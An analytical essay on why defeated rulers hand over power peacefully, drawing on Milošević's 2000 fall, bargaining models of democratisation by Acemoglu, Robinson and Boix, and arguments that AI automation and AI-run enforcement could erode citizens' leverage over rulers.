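# Peaceful transfers of power when rulers no longer need soldiers, workers and taxpayers

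## What makes a defeated ruler leave office

A peaceful turnover takes place when an incumbent who has lost an election, or reached the legal end of a term, hands over office without violence. In long-established democracies this happens every few years. Until the last day, the outgoing ruler, not the winner, commands the army, the police and the treasury. Political scientists and economists disagree about why the loser leaves. One group of theories holds that losers leave because rulers cannot govern without people who work, pay taxes and obey orders, and those people could stop. Some writers now argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could do the work and carry out the orders instead, which would remove the basis for peaceful turnover.

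The dependence is easiest to see where a loser tried to stay and could not.

### Belgrade, autumn 2000

Slobodan Milošević, president of what remained of Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro), called an early election for 24 September 2000, with about nine months of his term left. *Whither the Bulldozer?* (Cevallos, 2001) describes him as confident that he had neutralised his opponents. Eighteen parties united against him behind Vojislav Koštunica, who was little known outside politics.

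The people who counted the votes were the first obstacle to Milošević staying in office. Opposition parties and civic groups had trained more than 15,000 volunteers to run exit polls and a parallel count. Opposition members also sat on the counting boards and signed the tallies together with the government's people, according to *Vojska Jugoslavije u događajima 5. oktobra 2000*, the historian Dimitrijević's (2021) study of the Yugoslav army's records. Milošević was so sure of winning that he had given his side no special instructions. Any falsification therefore had to happen higher up, where he found people willing to help. The European election observers at ODIHR (2000) passed on an account from Belgrade that the chairman of the federal election commission took a piece of paper from his pocket and, without any deliberation, read out a result that required a second round. OHR's *RTRS News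 Summary* (2000) gave the official figures as 48.96 per cent for Koštunica and 38.62 for Milošević, which left Koštunica about one point short of a majority. The constitutional court annulled parts of the election on 4 October, the broadcaster RFE/RL (2000) reported. The chief justice told RFE/RL the next day that this voided the whole vote and that Milošević "can serve out his term".

So the two bodies with formal authority over the result had both cooperated, and the president had a legal ground for staying, but he lacked the cooperation of people lower down.

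About 7,000 miners at Kolubara, whose coal was essential to Serbia's electricity, had been on strike since 29 September. General Nebojša Pavković, the army's chief of staff, went to the mine with government officials and negotiated into the early hours. Local radio, cited by The Independent, said the visitors threatened the miners with compulsory work orders and the miners refused. The newspaper also said that one of the mine's directors was reportedly under suspicion because he would not put pressure on the strikers. On 4 October hundreds of police arrived. *Power and persuasion* (Binnendijk and Marovic, 2006) reports that the miners telephoned people in the nearby towns, who came to defend them, and that the police ignored the order to disperse the crowd. The strike also kept these officers out of Belgrade, and one opposition leader later said he had wanted to keep the police busy in different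 places.

On 5 October several hundred thousand people converged on Belgrade. The night before, police commanders had told Zoran Đinđić, the opposition's chief organiser, that they would not carry out their orders. Đinđić had also met the commander of the state security service's special-operations unit, who agreed to keep his men inactive. The army made no such promise. Its records show that between 2 and 4 October it formed groups of armour and engineers to clear roadblocks on the routes into the city, and that on the morning of the 5th Pavković ordered troops to stop "destructive" demonstrators from passing. The records also show that commanders doubted their own men. Pavković complained in writing that professional soldiers were commenting on his orders, and the general in charge of the Belgrade corps forbade his troops to join opposition activities. In the end Pavković ignored several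 of Milošević's telephone calls and kept his forces off the streets. The crowd took the parliament and the state television building.

The next day, Russia offered Koštunica its support and the army indicated that it would obey him, according to HeraldNet's *Milosevic finally concedes defeat in Yugoslav election*. RFE/RL reported that the constitutional court found Koštunica had won after all. Milošević congratulated him on television that evening.

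Accounts of these days come largely from the winning side. Marovic belonged to Otpor, the student movement that did much to organise the protests, and the story of the night-time promises comes from Đinđić himself. According to DW, Milošević told the police to open fire on the demonstrators and also wanted the army to attack from the air, but generals and police officers would not carry out the order. Dimitrijević's documents support a less heroic account of the army, in which it prepared, hesitated, and then a telephone call went unanswered. He thinks that Pavković and the special-operations commander were trying to secure a place in the next regime, and concludes that only the size of the movement and the general discontent kept the army from intervening. If he is right, the refusals depended on one another, since the generals might well have obeyed if fewer people had been protesting.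 Dimitrijević writes that there were no victims that day, but Cevallos records injuries on both sides and the death of one young woman, though reports differ on the circumstances.

The events in Belgrade can't fully settle why defeated rulers leave, because Milošević left after people had refused to obey him, while an ordinary loser leaves before anyone has to refuse. If refusal explains ordinary turnovers too, the losers must foresee it, and their foresight is much harder to observe than refusal itself.

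### How rare and how recent turnover is

The philosopher Karl Popper judged political systems by whether they allow rulers to be removed peacefully. He argued that theorists from Plato to Marx had asked who should rule. *The open society and its enemies revisited* (Popper, 1988) restates the question he had proposed instead in 1945, which was how to constitute the state so that "bad rulers can be got rid of without bloodshed, without violence". His answer was a constitution under which a majority vote can dismiss the government. He defended this procedure on the grounds that nobody had yet invented a better one, not that majorities are usually right. His criterion is a standard for constitutions and does not explain why a government that has lost the vote should accept its dismissal.

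In 1991, the political scientist Adam Przeworski defined democracy as "a system in which parties lose elections" (quoted in Marx, Pons and Rollet). Scholars call this definition minimal because it leaves out equality, rights and good government. It requires only that those in office can lose an election and that they leave when they do.

Peaceful transfers of power through elections are recent and scattered. *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (Przeworski, 2014) draws on about 3,000 elections held around the world between 1788 and 2008. The first peaceful handover from one party to another after an election took place in the United States in 1801. As of 2008, sixty-eight countries, including Russia and China, had never had one. First handovers are rare partly because incumbents seldom lose and partly because those who lose often stay in office. Later handovers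 come faster. On average, countries took nine elections to reach the first, 3.4 more to reach the second and 2.3 more to reach the third.

Przeworski interprets this as learning: each defeated ruler who leaves office and survives makes leaving look safer to the next. The figures are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, because countries that reach a third alternation may also differ from the rest in wealth or in how much their rulers depend on citizens, which could produce the same pattern. The data also end in 2008.

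### Why a written rule does not enforce itself

In 2000, Yugoslavia had an electoral law, a commission to apply it and a court to interpret it. Within three days, that court voided the presidential election and then declared the opposition candidate the winner. The law was the same for both rulings, but by the second the police and the army were no longer willing to obey the defeated president.

A *formal guarantee* is a written or built-in rule that a defeated ruler must leave. It may be a constitution, a statute or, in some recent proposals, an instruction inside an AI system. The rule only sets out what people ought to do, so it depends on people to count votes honestly, rule on disputes and stop taking the loser's orders. A second rule can require them to do this, but it also needs people to uphold it, and the regress stops only at people who have their own reasons to comply. For the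 same reason, a ruler's promise to leave next time may convince nobody. This is the commitment problem at the centre of the bargaining theories.

A rule is *self-enforcing* when each powerful party finds it better to obey than to break, given what the others would do. The better choice can therefore change when others' behavior changes, even if the law and each person's duty stay the same. This happened to Serbian police commanders under Milošević in the autumn of 2000. Those who said openly, soon after the vote, that they would not act against protesters lost their posts at once. Colonel Živko Trajković, who led an anti-terrorist unit, was out by 28 September. A week later, many commanders were privately saying that they would not act either, and a huge crowd was on its way, so anyone who fired on the protesters would have been the one at risk.

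*Enforcers* here are the soldiers, police and officials who carry out a ruler's orders and can refuse them. *Leverage* is the power to harm a ruler by withholding something the ruler needs, such as labour, taxes or obedience. Enforcers, miners and taxpayers all have it. Strategists of non-violent protest have long held that governments rely on routine cooperation which people can withdraw, a view set out in the United States Institute of Peace's *Strategic Nonviolent Conflict*. Otpor's leaders had studied this literature and gave their activists translations of it. Belgrade therefore shows that the theory can work as a deliberate plan, but it is weaker evidence that the same mechanism operates where nobody has planned anything.

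A little algebra shows where leverage enters the loser's decision. Let L be what leaving is worth to the loser, including safety, property and the chance of winning next time. Let S be the value of holding on successfully and F the value of trying and failing, which may mean prison. Let q be the probability that enough people cooperate for the attempt to succeed. A loser who weighs only these things will leave when

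L > qS + (1 − q)F.

Suppose, for illustration, that S is 100, L is 40 and F is 0. The loser then leaves if q is below 0.4. Enforcers who might refuse orders lower q. Strikers and tax refusers lower S, because office is worth less in a country without electricity or revenue. At Kolubara the strikers also lowered q by drawing police away from the capital. If machines could do the enforcing and q rose to 0.9, the same loser would leave only if L were above 90. The inequality does not show which term decides whether losers leave in real elections, and much of the disagreement among theorists is about that. A high L can lead a loser to leave even when q is high.

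### Winning the vote, leaving office and keeping democracy

Writers on this subject often conflate three outcomes, though one can happen without the others. The first is that a challenger wins the vote, which means that the challenger gets more support and an honest count records it. The second is that the loser leaves office after that election. The third is that democracy lasts, which means that for decades the country keeps holding elections that governments can lose.

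In Serbia the opposition won the vote on 24 September, and the defeated ruler left office on 6 October. It was still unclear whether democracy would last, and Cevallos, writing the following summer, called the transition far from complete. In *Stolen Elections*, Thompson and Kuntz (2004) connect the vote to his departure. They argue that a stolen election leads people to expect the opposition to succeed, enrages the cheated voters, and tests the loyalty of the regime's own staff. On this view, the vote mattered even though the ruler ignored it, because miners and police commanders learned from it how many others were on their side, though they still had to act.

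An electoral system can collapse even after several defeated rulers have left office, and Przeworski treats the rulers' departure and the system's survival as separate questions. In his data, Germany had been through three alternations when its electoral system collapsed in 1933, and Chile had been through five before its own collapsed in 1973. The risk of collapse falls steeply as alternations accumulate. In the record up to 2008, it reaches zero somewhere between five and nine alternations, depending on whether one counts doubtful cases such as Italy in 1922 and France in 1940. That record does not rule out a later collapse. Popper pointed out that a people may also vote freely for someone who then abolishes voting.

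A theory of why elites once gave workers the vote is about how democracy begins and lasts, and it needs a further argument to explain why a particular defeated president leaves office. AI systems that sway voters would change who wins, while *AI enforcement*, meaning surveillance, policing and military force carried out by AI systems and machines with few or no human enforcers, would more directly affect whether the loser leaves.

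### The question in two parts

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, researchers at the University of Toronto, warn in *Two scholars ask whether democracy can survive* (Hindustan Times) that governments now depend on their citizens for money, but mass automation by AI would leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them. They write that protests and strikes would then lose their force, and automated security services could make even revolution impossible.

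The argument combines a historical claim, that peaceful turnover depended on cooperation people could withdraw, with a forecast that AI able to replace those people would remove that basis. The historical claim could be true and the forecast still false. It is also possible that peaceful turnover never depended on soldiers and miners, in which case it could survive even if machines replaced all of them.

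Some hold that defeated rulers leave because workers, taxpayers and enforcers could refuse to cooperate if they stayed, so replacing these people with machines would remove that reason. Others think losers leave for a different reason, such as the prospect of winning again, which automation might not affect. A third group agrees that rulers have always depended on other people and expects this to continue, but thinks the power to refuse will pass to whoever builds, supplies and runs the machines.

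## The bargaining theories of Acemoglu, Robinson and Boix

Britain's Parliament answered to a small propertied minority when it extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. The new voters were poorer and likely to want higher taxes on the rich. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson and the political scientist Carles Boix have built the best-known models of why a ruling group would do this. In their models, citizens have some leverage over rulers before they can vote. Acemoglu and Robinson shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) lists a series of papers on this subject, beginning in 2000, among their contributions.

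### What a frightened elite can do

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, describe a society governed by a rich elite that would prefer to pay no tax. The poorer citizens are the majority and have no vote, but at times, such as during a war or a slump, they can organise well enough to overthrow the elite. The elite can give them money while the danger lasts, or it can extend the vote and let the majority set taxes from then on. In their 2006 book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, they add the option of suppressing the citizens by force.

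The argument in these models depends on citizens' power coming and going. The book's example is Venezuela, where managers of the state oil company and other opponents of President Hugo Chávez crippled the economy for two months from December 2002. Chávez conceded nothing until the strike was under way, and the strikers could not continue indefinitely because they and their families were suffering too. The sociologist Göran Therborn noticed that many countries became democratic just after wars. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is because citizens make up the army, which gives them a similar advantage until the state demobilises them.

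A revolt also needs people to take part. Each citizen would benefit from a successful revolution whether or not he risked his life for it, so each has a reason to stay at home. The models assume that leaders have solved this problem. The book offers some evidence that leaders can, usually by rewarding those who take part. The Viet Minh, the communist-led independence movement in Vietnam, gave peasants who cooperated their own land, although the party would have preferred collective farms. Such efforts are hard to sustain, which is another reason the threat of revolution in the model is temporary.

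### When revolt is a credible threat

Let θ be the elite's share of national income and μ the cost of revolution, meaning the share of income that a revolution would destroy. If total income is Y, citizens together receive (1 − θ)Y while the elite rules and pays no tax. After a revolution they take everything that is left, which is (1 − μ)Y. Revolt is worth it for them when

(1 − μ)Y > (1 − θ)Y, which is the same as θ > μ.

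The elite therefore has reason to fear revolution when its share of income exceeds the cost of revolution. The risk is greater in a more unequal society, because the elite has more that can be seized.

The condition matters even if no revolution ever takes place, because the elite responds to a threat only if citizens would carry it out. The book gives the example of citizens who demand all the elite's money and threaten to blow up the world, themselves included. The elite can safely refuse, since the citizens would rather live with nothing than die. But when θ is greater than μ, citizens would do better by revolting than by accepting the elite's preferred policy, so the elite has to offer them something.

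Acemoglu and Robinson use μ loosely, to cover physical destruction, how much of the economy citizens could run after taking it over, and how hard it is for them to organise. Withheld labour has no variable of its own. They list strikes among the ways to threaten the elite, but in the equations the elite gives way because it risks losing everything. The model is therefore about leverage in a broad sense, and it doesn't show that workers' ability to stop working would be enough to make the elite give way if they couldn't also overthrow it.

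### Why a promise will not do

Paying citizens off for a year or two costs the elite less than giving up control of taxation for good. But once the threat of revolt has passed, the elite will still be in charge and nothing will stop it from cancelling the payments. Citizens can foresee this commitment problem, so they may revolt while they can, although both sides would have been better off with a promise that the elite was sure to keep.

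Extending the vote solves the commitment problem by letting the poor majority set next year's tax rate, rather than having to trust the elite to set it.

The 2000 paper simply assumes that the elite cannot take the vote back. The book gives reasons why a law giving people the vote should be harder to cancel than a promise of money. Political institutions tend to last longer than policies, partly because people invest in them. After the Reform Act of 1867, for example, the Conservative and Liberal parties built networks of local clubs and organisers to reach the new voters, and these networks would have lost their value if elections had stopped. They also made it easier to bring people out in defence of the vote.

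The book applies a similar argument, taken from the economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast, to the English revolution of 1688. Parliament removed James II with the help of a Dutch army that it could not rely on in every future dispute with a king. While it was strong, Parliament made its meetings regular and took control of public finance. Later kings could not easily default, in part because members of Parliament held much of the debt. In both examples the rule lasted because people with some power of their own had a reason to defend it. Commitment in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory therefore depends on leverage that survives the crisis in a different form, held by parties, clubs and creditors.

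### A worked example

Suppose a society of 100 people has a total income of 1,000. Twenty of them form the elite and receive 600, or 30 each, so θ is 60 per cent. The other eighty share 400, or 5 each. If a revolution would destroy 52 per cent of all income, the eighty would share the remaining 480, or 6 each. Since this is more than they have now, the threat of revolution is credible.

The government now taxes everyone at the same rate t and divides the proceeds equally among all 100 people. Taxation also wastes some income through evasion and lost effort, in this example t²/2 of the total. Each citizen then pays 5t and receives 10(t − t²/2), a net gain of 5t − 5t², which is greatest when t is one half. Under democracy, the citizens therefore choose a 50 per cent tax, which leaves each of them with 6.25 and each member of the elite with 18.75.

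If the elite keeps power and promises the same tax, citizens have to guess whether it will pay. Suppose they think there is an even chance that the elite will return the tax to zero. The promise is then worth 5.625 to each of them, halfway between 5 and 6.25. That is less than the 6 they could get by revolting, so they reject the promise.

Repression is the remaining alternative. Suppose it always works but destroys half of everyone's income. A member of the elite would end up with 15, compared with 18.75 under democracy and nothing after a revolution, so the elite extends the vote.

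Changing the two costs changes its choice:

| Cost of revolution | Cost of repression | Elite's best choice | Income per elite member | Income per citizen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 50% | Extend the vote | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 57% | 50% | Promise an 18% tax | 28.1 (expected) | 5.4 (expected) |
| 65% | 50% | Concede nothing | 30 | 5 |
| 52% | 20% | Repress | 24 | 4 |
| 57% | 2% | Repress | 29.4 | 4.9 |

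With these numbers, the elite extends the vote only if the cost of revolution is between 50 and 55 per cent. Below 50 per cent, even democracy would not satisfy the citizens. Above 55 per cent, the elite offers only an unreliable promise, and at still higher costs it offers nothing. The exact range depends on the figures chosen, but citizens can be too strong as well as too weak for the elite to prevent revolution by extending the vote.

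The elite prefers repression to democracy whenever repression costs less than 37.5 per cent of income, because each member would lose that share to the voters under democracy. When repression costs almost nothing, the elite represses even where a modest promise would have kept the peace.

AI enforcement would appear in this table as a lower cost of repression. Automation, however, could strengthen the threat of revolt. If owning the machines raised the elite's share of income from 60 to 70 per cent, revolt would become worthwhile again even at a cost of 65 per cent, because θ would exceed μ. Automation weakens citizens in this model only if it makes revolution costlier or repression cheaper by enough to outweigh the elite's larger share of income.

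### Rare threats and frequent ones

The even chance in the example is a simplification. In the 2000 paper, which Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) corrected, the credibility of a promise depends on how often citizens can threaten the elite. The elite pays citizens only in the years when they can threaten it.

In the example, suppose that citizens value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's and expect the 50 per cent tax only in dangerous years. They would accept this if at least 78 per cent of future years were dangerous. If one year in ten were dangerous, they would revolt, so the elite would have to extend the vote. The outcome is less clear for frequencies in between, because citizens who expect to get the vote at the next crisis may accept money at this one.

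The theory implies, surprisingly, that a well-organised working class may be less likely to win democracy, because it can force the elite to keep paying it year after year. Acemoglu and Robinson apply this to Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe and introduced a welfare state while the old elite stayed in control. Britain's labour movement was weaker, and its workers got the vote. The German case fits only if democracy means more than voting, since after 1870 all men over 25 could vote for a parliament that had no power to appoint ministers. The theory may also fit too many cases. If it can explain both pensions for strong workers and the vote for weaker ones, neither country counts as evidence until we measure how often the elite felt threatened, independently of what it conceded.

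### Coups against democracy

The elite still has reasons to resist under democracy. In the worked example, suppose the elite could retake power at a cost of half of everyone's income for one year. Each member of the elite would receive 15 instead of 18.75 that year, but 30 the next year if it was quiet, which would more than make up for the loss.

*A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) makes this possible by letting the rich mount coups. The economy alternates between normal years and recessions. Everyone has less income to lose from turmoil in a recession, so both revolutions and coups become more tempting then. The poor can try to prevent a coup by cutting taxes, but they now have a commitment problem of their own, because the rich know that taxes will go up again once the recession ends.

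What happens next depends on the cost of a coup. When it is high, democracy is safe and the majority sets whatever tax it likes. When it is moderate, democracy survives because the majority lowers taxes whenever a coup threatens. When it is low, even a tax of zero cannot prevent a coup, and the country moves back and forth between regimes. The paper's example is Argentina, where universal male suffrage took effect in 1912 and coups followed in 1930, 1955 and 1976, with returns to democracy in 1946, 1973 and 1983.

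Inequality makes coups more likely in this model, since a poorer majority votes for higher taxes. Land reform or wider education could therefore protect democracy in the long run by reducing the demand for redistribution. But opponents of such a reform have an incentive to stage a coup before it is complete. Acemoglu and Robinson mention the coups in Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973, after which landowners got their land back.

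The evidence on which democracies survive gives less support to the emphasis on inequality. *Anxieties of Democracy and Distribution*, an essay from the American Social Science Research Council, says that income per head matters more for the survival of democracy than inequality does, with India as a prominent exception. The 2001 paper can explain part of this, since it suggests that rich countries may keep their democracies because their economies are more stable. But in that case the depth of recessions matters most, and the conflict over taxes explains less.

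### Boix: what democracy would cost the rich

Carles Boix set out his theory in the book *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003), and an earlier working paper, *Democracy and inequality* (2001), contains the formal model. Like Acemoglu and Robinson, he expects a poor majority to vote for taxes on the rich, and the rich to foresee this. The rich compare the taxes they would pay under democracy with the cost of keeping the poor out of power by force. In the simplest case, where the poor would give in to force, the rich accept democracy when the taxes would be lower than that cost.

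The elite's tax bill under democracy depends partly on inequality. The voter in the middle of the income distribution gains more from redistribution the further his income lies below the average. In the worked example, if the elite's share of income falls from 60 to 30 per cent, the citizens' preferred tax rate falls from 50 to 12.5 per cent, and the share of income that a member of the elite loses under democracy falls from 37.5 to about 5 per cent. Few methods of repression would then be cheap enough to be worth using.

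Whether the elite accepts democracy also depends on whether its wealth can leave the country. The owner of land or an oilfield cannot take it abroad, so voters can tax it heavily. Money and skills can move, and voters who know this will tax them lightly. In the earlier example of the unequal society, where the elite has a 60 per cent share, if the threat of departure keeps the tax to 10 per cent, democracy costs a member of the elite about 7 per cent of his income. If repression costs 20 per cent, the elite would repress when its wealth was in land and accept democracy when it was in mobile capital, even though inequality was the same.

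Boix's model also includes a middle class, which allows a regime between dictatorship and full democracy, where the rich share the vote with the middle class and exclude the poor. The middle class always prefers this to full democracy, because it shares in the taxes paid by the rich without supporting anyone poorer. Each group also has to decide whether to fight the arrangement or accept it. Britain after 1832 looks more like this arrangement than like the two-group model, in which giving the vote to part of the population is useless as a commitment unless the poor become a majority of voters.

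The theory also helps explain some old cases that the usual link between wealth and democracy does not. Medieval Swiss cantons and the farming states of the north-eastern United States in the early nineteenth century had forms of popular government long before they had industry. Boix attributes this to their relative equality. He tests his argument on about fifty countries, mostly between 1965 and 1990, and on historical data covering a century and a half.

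Boix agrees with Acemoglu and Robinson that conflict over income drives the choice of regime and that the rich will not share power if using force is easy enough. Acemoglu and Robinson's book also takes up his point about immobile wealth, in its chapters on land and on financial globalisation. They disagree more sharply about equality. Boix argues that a more equal society is more likely to become democratic, while Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a very equal society may never do so, because its citizens have too little to gain from revolt to pose a threat. In Acemoglu and Robinson's coup model, a very unequal society may become democratic but then lose its democracy repeatedly. Together, Acemoglu and Robinson's papers suggest that lasting democracy is most likely at moderate levels of inequality.

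The theories also differ on the role of citizens' leverage. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory requires a temporary threat that makes promises worthless. Boix's doesn't, because the rich may accept democracy once it costs them little, even if the poor are no more dangerous than before. If Boix is right, citizens' loss of leverage would do less harm in a country where the rich have little to fear from voters.

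### Does fear of revolt explain the vote?

Acemoglu and Robinson support their theory with history, mostly from Britain. The 1832 Reform Act followed the Luddite riots, the Peterloo massacre and the Swing riots of 1830, in which farm labourers broke threshing machines and burned hayricks. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform, said its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The second Reform Act, which increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, came a year after riots in Hyde Park. This sequence is suggestive, but a reformer addressing a hostile Parliament had good reason to talk about revolution whether he feared it or not. Acemoglu and Robinson describe the American evidence as more mixed.

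Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck tested the claim within England in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015). The Swing riots took place between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, and were far more common in some constituencies than others. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and compared the counts with the share of seats that supporters of reform won there in 1831. Voters who had seen the violence at close range were more likely to elect reformers. The comparison is valuable because these places had the same national government and much the same access to new political ideas. But the riots did not break out at random, and some districts might have been turning towards reform anyway.

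The test also supports only one part of the theory. After 1832 the electorate numbered 813,000, and some 23 million people still had no vote, including most of the farm labourers who had frightened the voters. Fear of revolt seems to have produced reform, but the reform did not give the rioters the control over taxes that would have satisfied them in the two-group model.

For Europe as a whole, Aidt and Peter Jensen, in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), measured the threat of revolution by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries. Domestic unrest is a poor measure of what a government feared before it reformed, because the reforms themselves might cause or prevent unrest. Foreign revolutions avoid much of that problem. Using two samples of countries between 1820 and 1938, they found that revolutions nearby made extensions of the vote more likely. They found some evidence that wars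 did the same, and little support for other explanations. But revolutions abroad also spread ideas and examples, so an elite may have come to doubt the justice of its rule as well as its safety.

The evidence about war suggests that citizens could bargain with rulers they were unable to overthrow, because they had something the state needed. Moritz von Knebel, a researcher at the Forethought Foundation, doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of modern democracy. In *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), he points out that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. That is weak evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson, whose citizens threaten the elite with strikes and crowds as much as with guns. His more interesting argument is that rulers needed large numbers of willing soldiers and the taxes to pay for them, and offered the vote in exchange.

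Some of the elite may also have wanted reform even without a threat of revolution. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, argue that the interests of Britain's elite and the new voters were less opposed than the threat models assume. Politicians can win a small electorate by handing out favours to particular groups, but with a larger one they have more reason to provide things that benefit everybody, and much of the elite stood to gain from that change. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that rivalry within the elite, changing values and pressure from the middle class all played some part, especially in votes for women, but they think the threat of revolution was the main reason poorer men got the vote.

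The evidence from more recent transitions is more evenly divided. *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012), by Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman, examines each democratic transition from 1980 to 2000 and finds that conflict between elites and poorer groups over distribution helped to bring about just over half of them. Many of these transitions took place in very unequal countries, where Boix would expect the rich to hold on to power. Fewer than a third of the cases in which democracy broke down involved this kind of conflict. Haggard and Kaufman had to judge each case individually, and finding conflict over distribution does not establish that the elite extended the vote to make a promise credible.

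The rich may also lose less from democracy than these theories imply. Britain's taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson count this in favour of their theory, but the period included the First World War. Across countries, democracy tends to raise tax revenue as a share of the economy but has no consistent effect on inequality. If elites expected only a small tax increase, they had less reason to resist extending the vote, and a smaller threat would have made them give way.

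I would put most weight on the two European studies, because they measure the threat separately from the reform.

### What the models leave out

These theories explain why a ruling class might share power with people who had none, and why it might later try to take that power back, but not why one party gives up office to another. The elite and the citizens each act as a single player. Once everyone has the vote, the voter in the middle of the income distribution sets the tax rate directly. The basic models contain no incumbent who could lose an election and then have to decide whether to leave. When one party replaces another under the same electorate, the middle voter remains the same person, so in the model no power has been transferred.

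In these theories, a coup is the closest equivalent to a defeated ruler staying in office. Like the elite planning a coup, a president who ignores an election result has to weigh what he would keep against the turmoil he would cause, and the losses from a coup in the 2001 paper could stand for strikes or lost revenue. But a coup in that paper always succeeds once enough of the elite takes part. The elite bears the losses from repression, but there are no soldiers or police who might refuse an order. Milošević's ability to stay depended on whether anyone would carry out his orders, and the models assume that someone would.

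## The argument that automation ends the leverage of workers and taxpayers

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, citizens frighten the elite by threatening to take everything it owns. Workers can also hurt an employer or a government in a more ordinary way, by stopping work or working badly. Acemoglu modeled this pressure separately in the essay *Harms of AI* (2021), which describes how an elite could lose its reason to share income with workers without anyone changing a law.

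### When cooperation costs more than it is worth

The economy in the model uses capital, K, and labour, L. Machines do a share I of all tasks and people do the rest. Output is

Y = K^I × L^(1 − I).

When I is small, output depends mostly on people. As I approaches 1, losing the workers makes less and less difference.

In the model, workers have an aspiration wage, which is the pay they think they deserve. If they get less, they withdraw their cooperation and each worker's productivity falls from 1 to a small fraction, δ. The elite can pay the aspiration wage and keep the economy at full output, or pay less and live on what the machines and uncooperative workers produce.

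The numbers below are illustrative. Let K be 2, L be 1 and the aspiration wage be 1. Let δ be 0.05, so that an uncooperative worker does a twentieth of the normal work. Suppose also that an elite that refuses to pay keeps whatever the economy still produces.

| Share of tasks automated | Full output | Elite's income if it pays | Elite's income if it refuses | Elite's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
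| 40% | 1.32 | 0.32 | 0.22 | Pay |
| 70% | 1.62 | 0.62 | 0.66 | Refuse |
| 90% | 1.87 | 0.87 | 1.38 | Refuse |

Withdrawing cooperation destroys about five-sixths of output at 40 per cent automation, but only about a quarter at 90 per cent. At 90 per cent, the elite would rather bear that loss than pay the aspiration wage, even though the wage has become easier to afford. It takes three-quarters of output in the first row of the table and only a little more than half in the last.

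The change is also sudden. Automation can rise steadily for years while workers go on receiving the same wage, but at about 67 per cent, with these numbers, the elite does better if it stops paying them. (The elite would also refuse to pay when automation is below about 10 per cent, because output would hardly cover the wage.) If the elite had to keep paying uncooperative workers their market share of output, it would switch at about 79 per cent instead.

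Acemoglu adds the caveat that productive automation can delay the switch. If K is 4 instead of 2, the elite keeps paying until machines do about 88 per cent of tasks, because each worker's cooperation adds more to output. At 40 per cent automation, workers would earn 1.04 in an ordinary labour market and would have no grievance. Automation therefore most threatens workers' leverage when it replaces people while adding little to output.

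The model leaves out revolt, since its workers can withhold effort but can't seize anything. In the last row of the table, the elite takes all the income. By the reasoning of Acemoglu's earlier work with Robinson, citizens with nothing would gain from any revolution that left something to share. The model therefore explains how strikes could lose their force, but a separate argument is needed to explain why revolution would too.

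It also contains no elections, but it bears on a defeated ruler because it affects how much staying in office is worth to him. In the earlier example, holding on was worth 100 and leaving was worth 40, so the loser left if his chance of success was below 0.4. If a general strike would cut the value of office to 60, that threshold rises to about 0.67. Machines that keep the economy running through the strike bring it back down to 0.4. But they don't make the police more willing to obey him, so a ruler who doubts his police may still leave.

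### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine have made the best-known popular version of the argument in a series of essays, *The Intelligence Curse*. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Drago's earlier essay, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Their reasoning can be set out as a chain:

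1. AI will come to do almost every job better and more cheaply than people can.
2. Building it takes immense capital, so a few companies and states will control it.
3. Companies will earn their money from AI instead of from employees' work, and states will live on taxes from those companies.
4. Powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can affect who holds power.
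5. When people no longer bring in money, schools, salaries and welfare stop paying for themselves, and any state that keeps funding them risks falling behind its rivals.
6. People without an income will then be unable to make demands, and a state with AI surveillance and cheap drones will have little to fear from an uprising.

The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diverse economies. Drago and Laine expect the curse of AI to be worse. An oil state still needs people to run its army and offices, and it has to prepare for the oil to run out. Neither would be true of a state that lived on AI.

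Some people reply that certain jobs will always belong to humans because, for example, parents will want a human teacher for their children. Drago and Laine answer that parents may well want one, but nobody powerful will have a reason to fund the school. This is a good answer if the people who set school budgets care only about future tax revenue. But in a democracy they also want to be re-elected, and parents vote, so the answer works only if votes have already stopped mattering. Automation may remove the revenue reason for looking after people, but a separate argument is needed to show that they will also lose their influence over who holds power.

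Drago and Laine seem to recognise this, since they think democracy is probably a precondition for escaping the curse. In an earlier essay, which he has since marked as out of date, Drago wrote that people in healthy democracies could vote their way out. So both writers treat elections as having some power of their own, which could withstand the economic incentives at least for a while.

They are more pessimistic about dictatorships. Some oil-rich rulers have built generous welfare states after a threat of revolt, but Drago and Laine argue that a ruler living on AI who did the same would still have an incentive to neglect people, could go back to repression later, and would have AI to help him spot the next revolt in time. The risk that he goes back on concessions is the commitment problem again. Acemoglu and Robinson's elite had to solve that problem because the citizens would one day be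 dangerous again. If the citizens never will be, the elite has no need to make its promises believable.

In the social contract chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine concede that an incentive doesn't make an outcome certain, because cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia. Their argument is about the long run and depends on competition between states. They borrow an example from MacInnes and colleagues' *Anarchy as Architect*. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons, and that elite dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power spread more widely. Rulers didn't have to prefer either arrangement for it to take hold, because states that organised themselves badly for the weapons of the day tended to lose.

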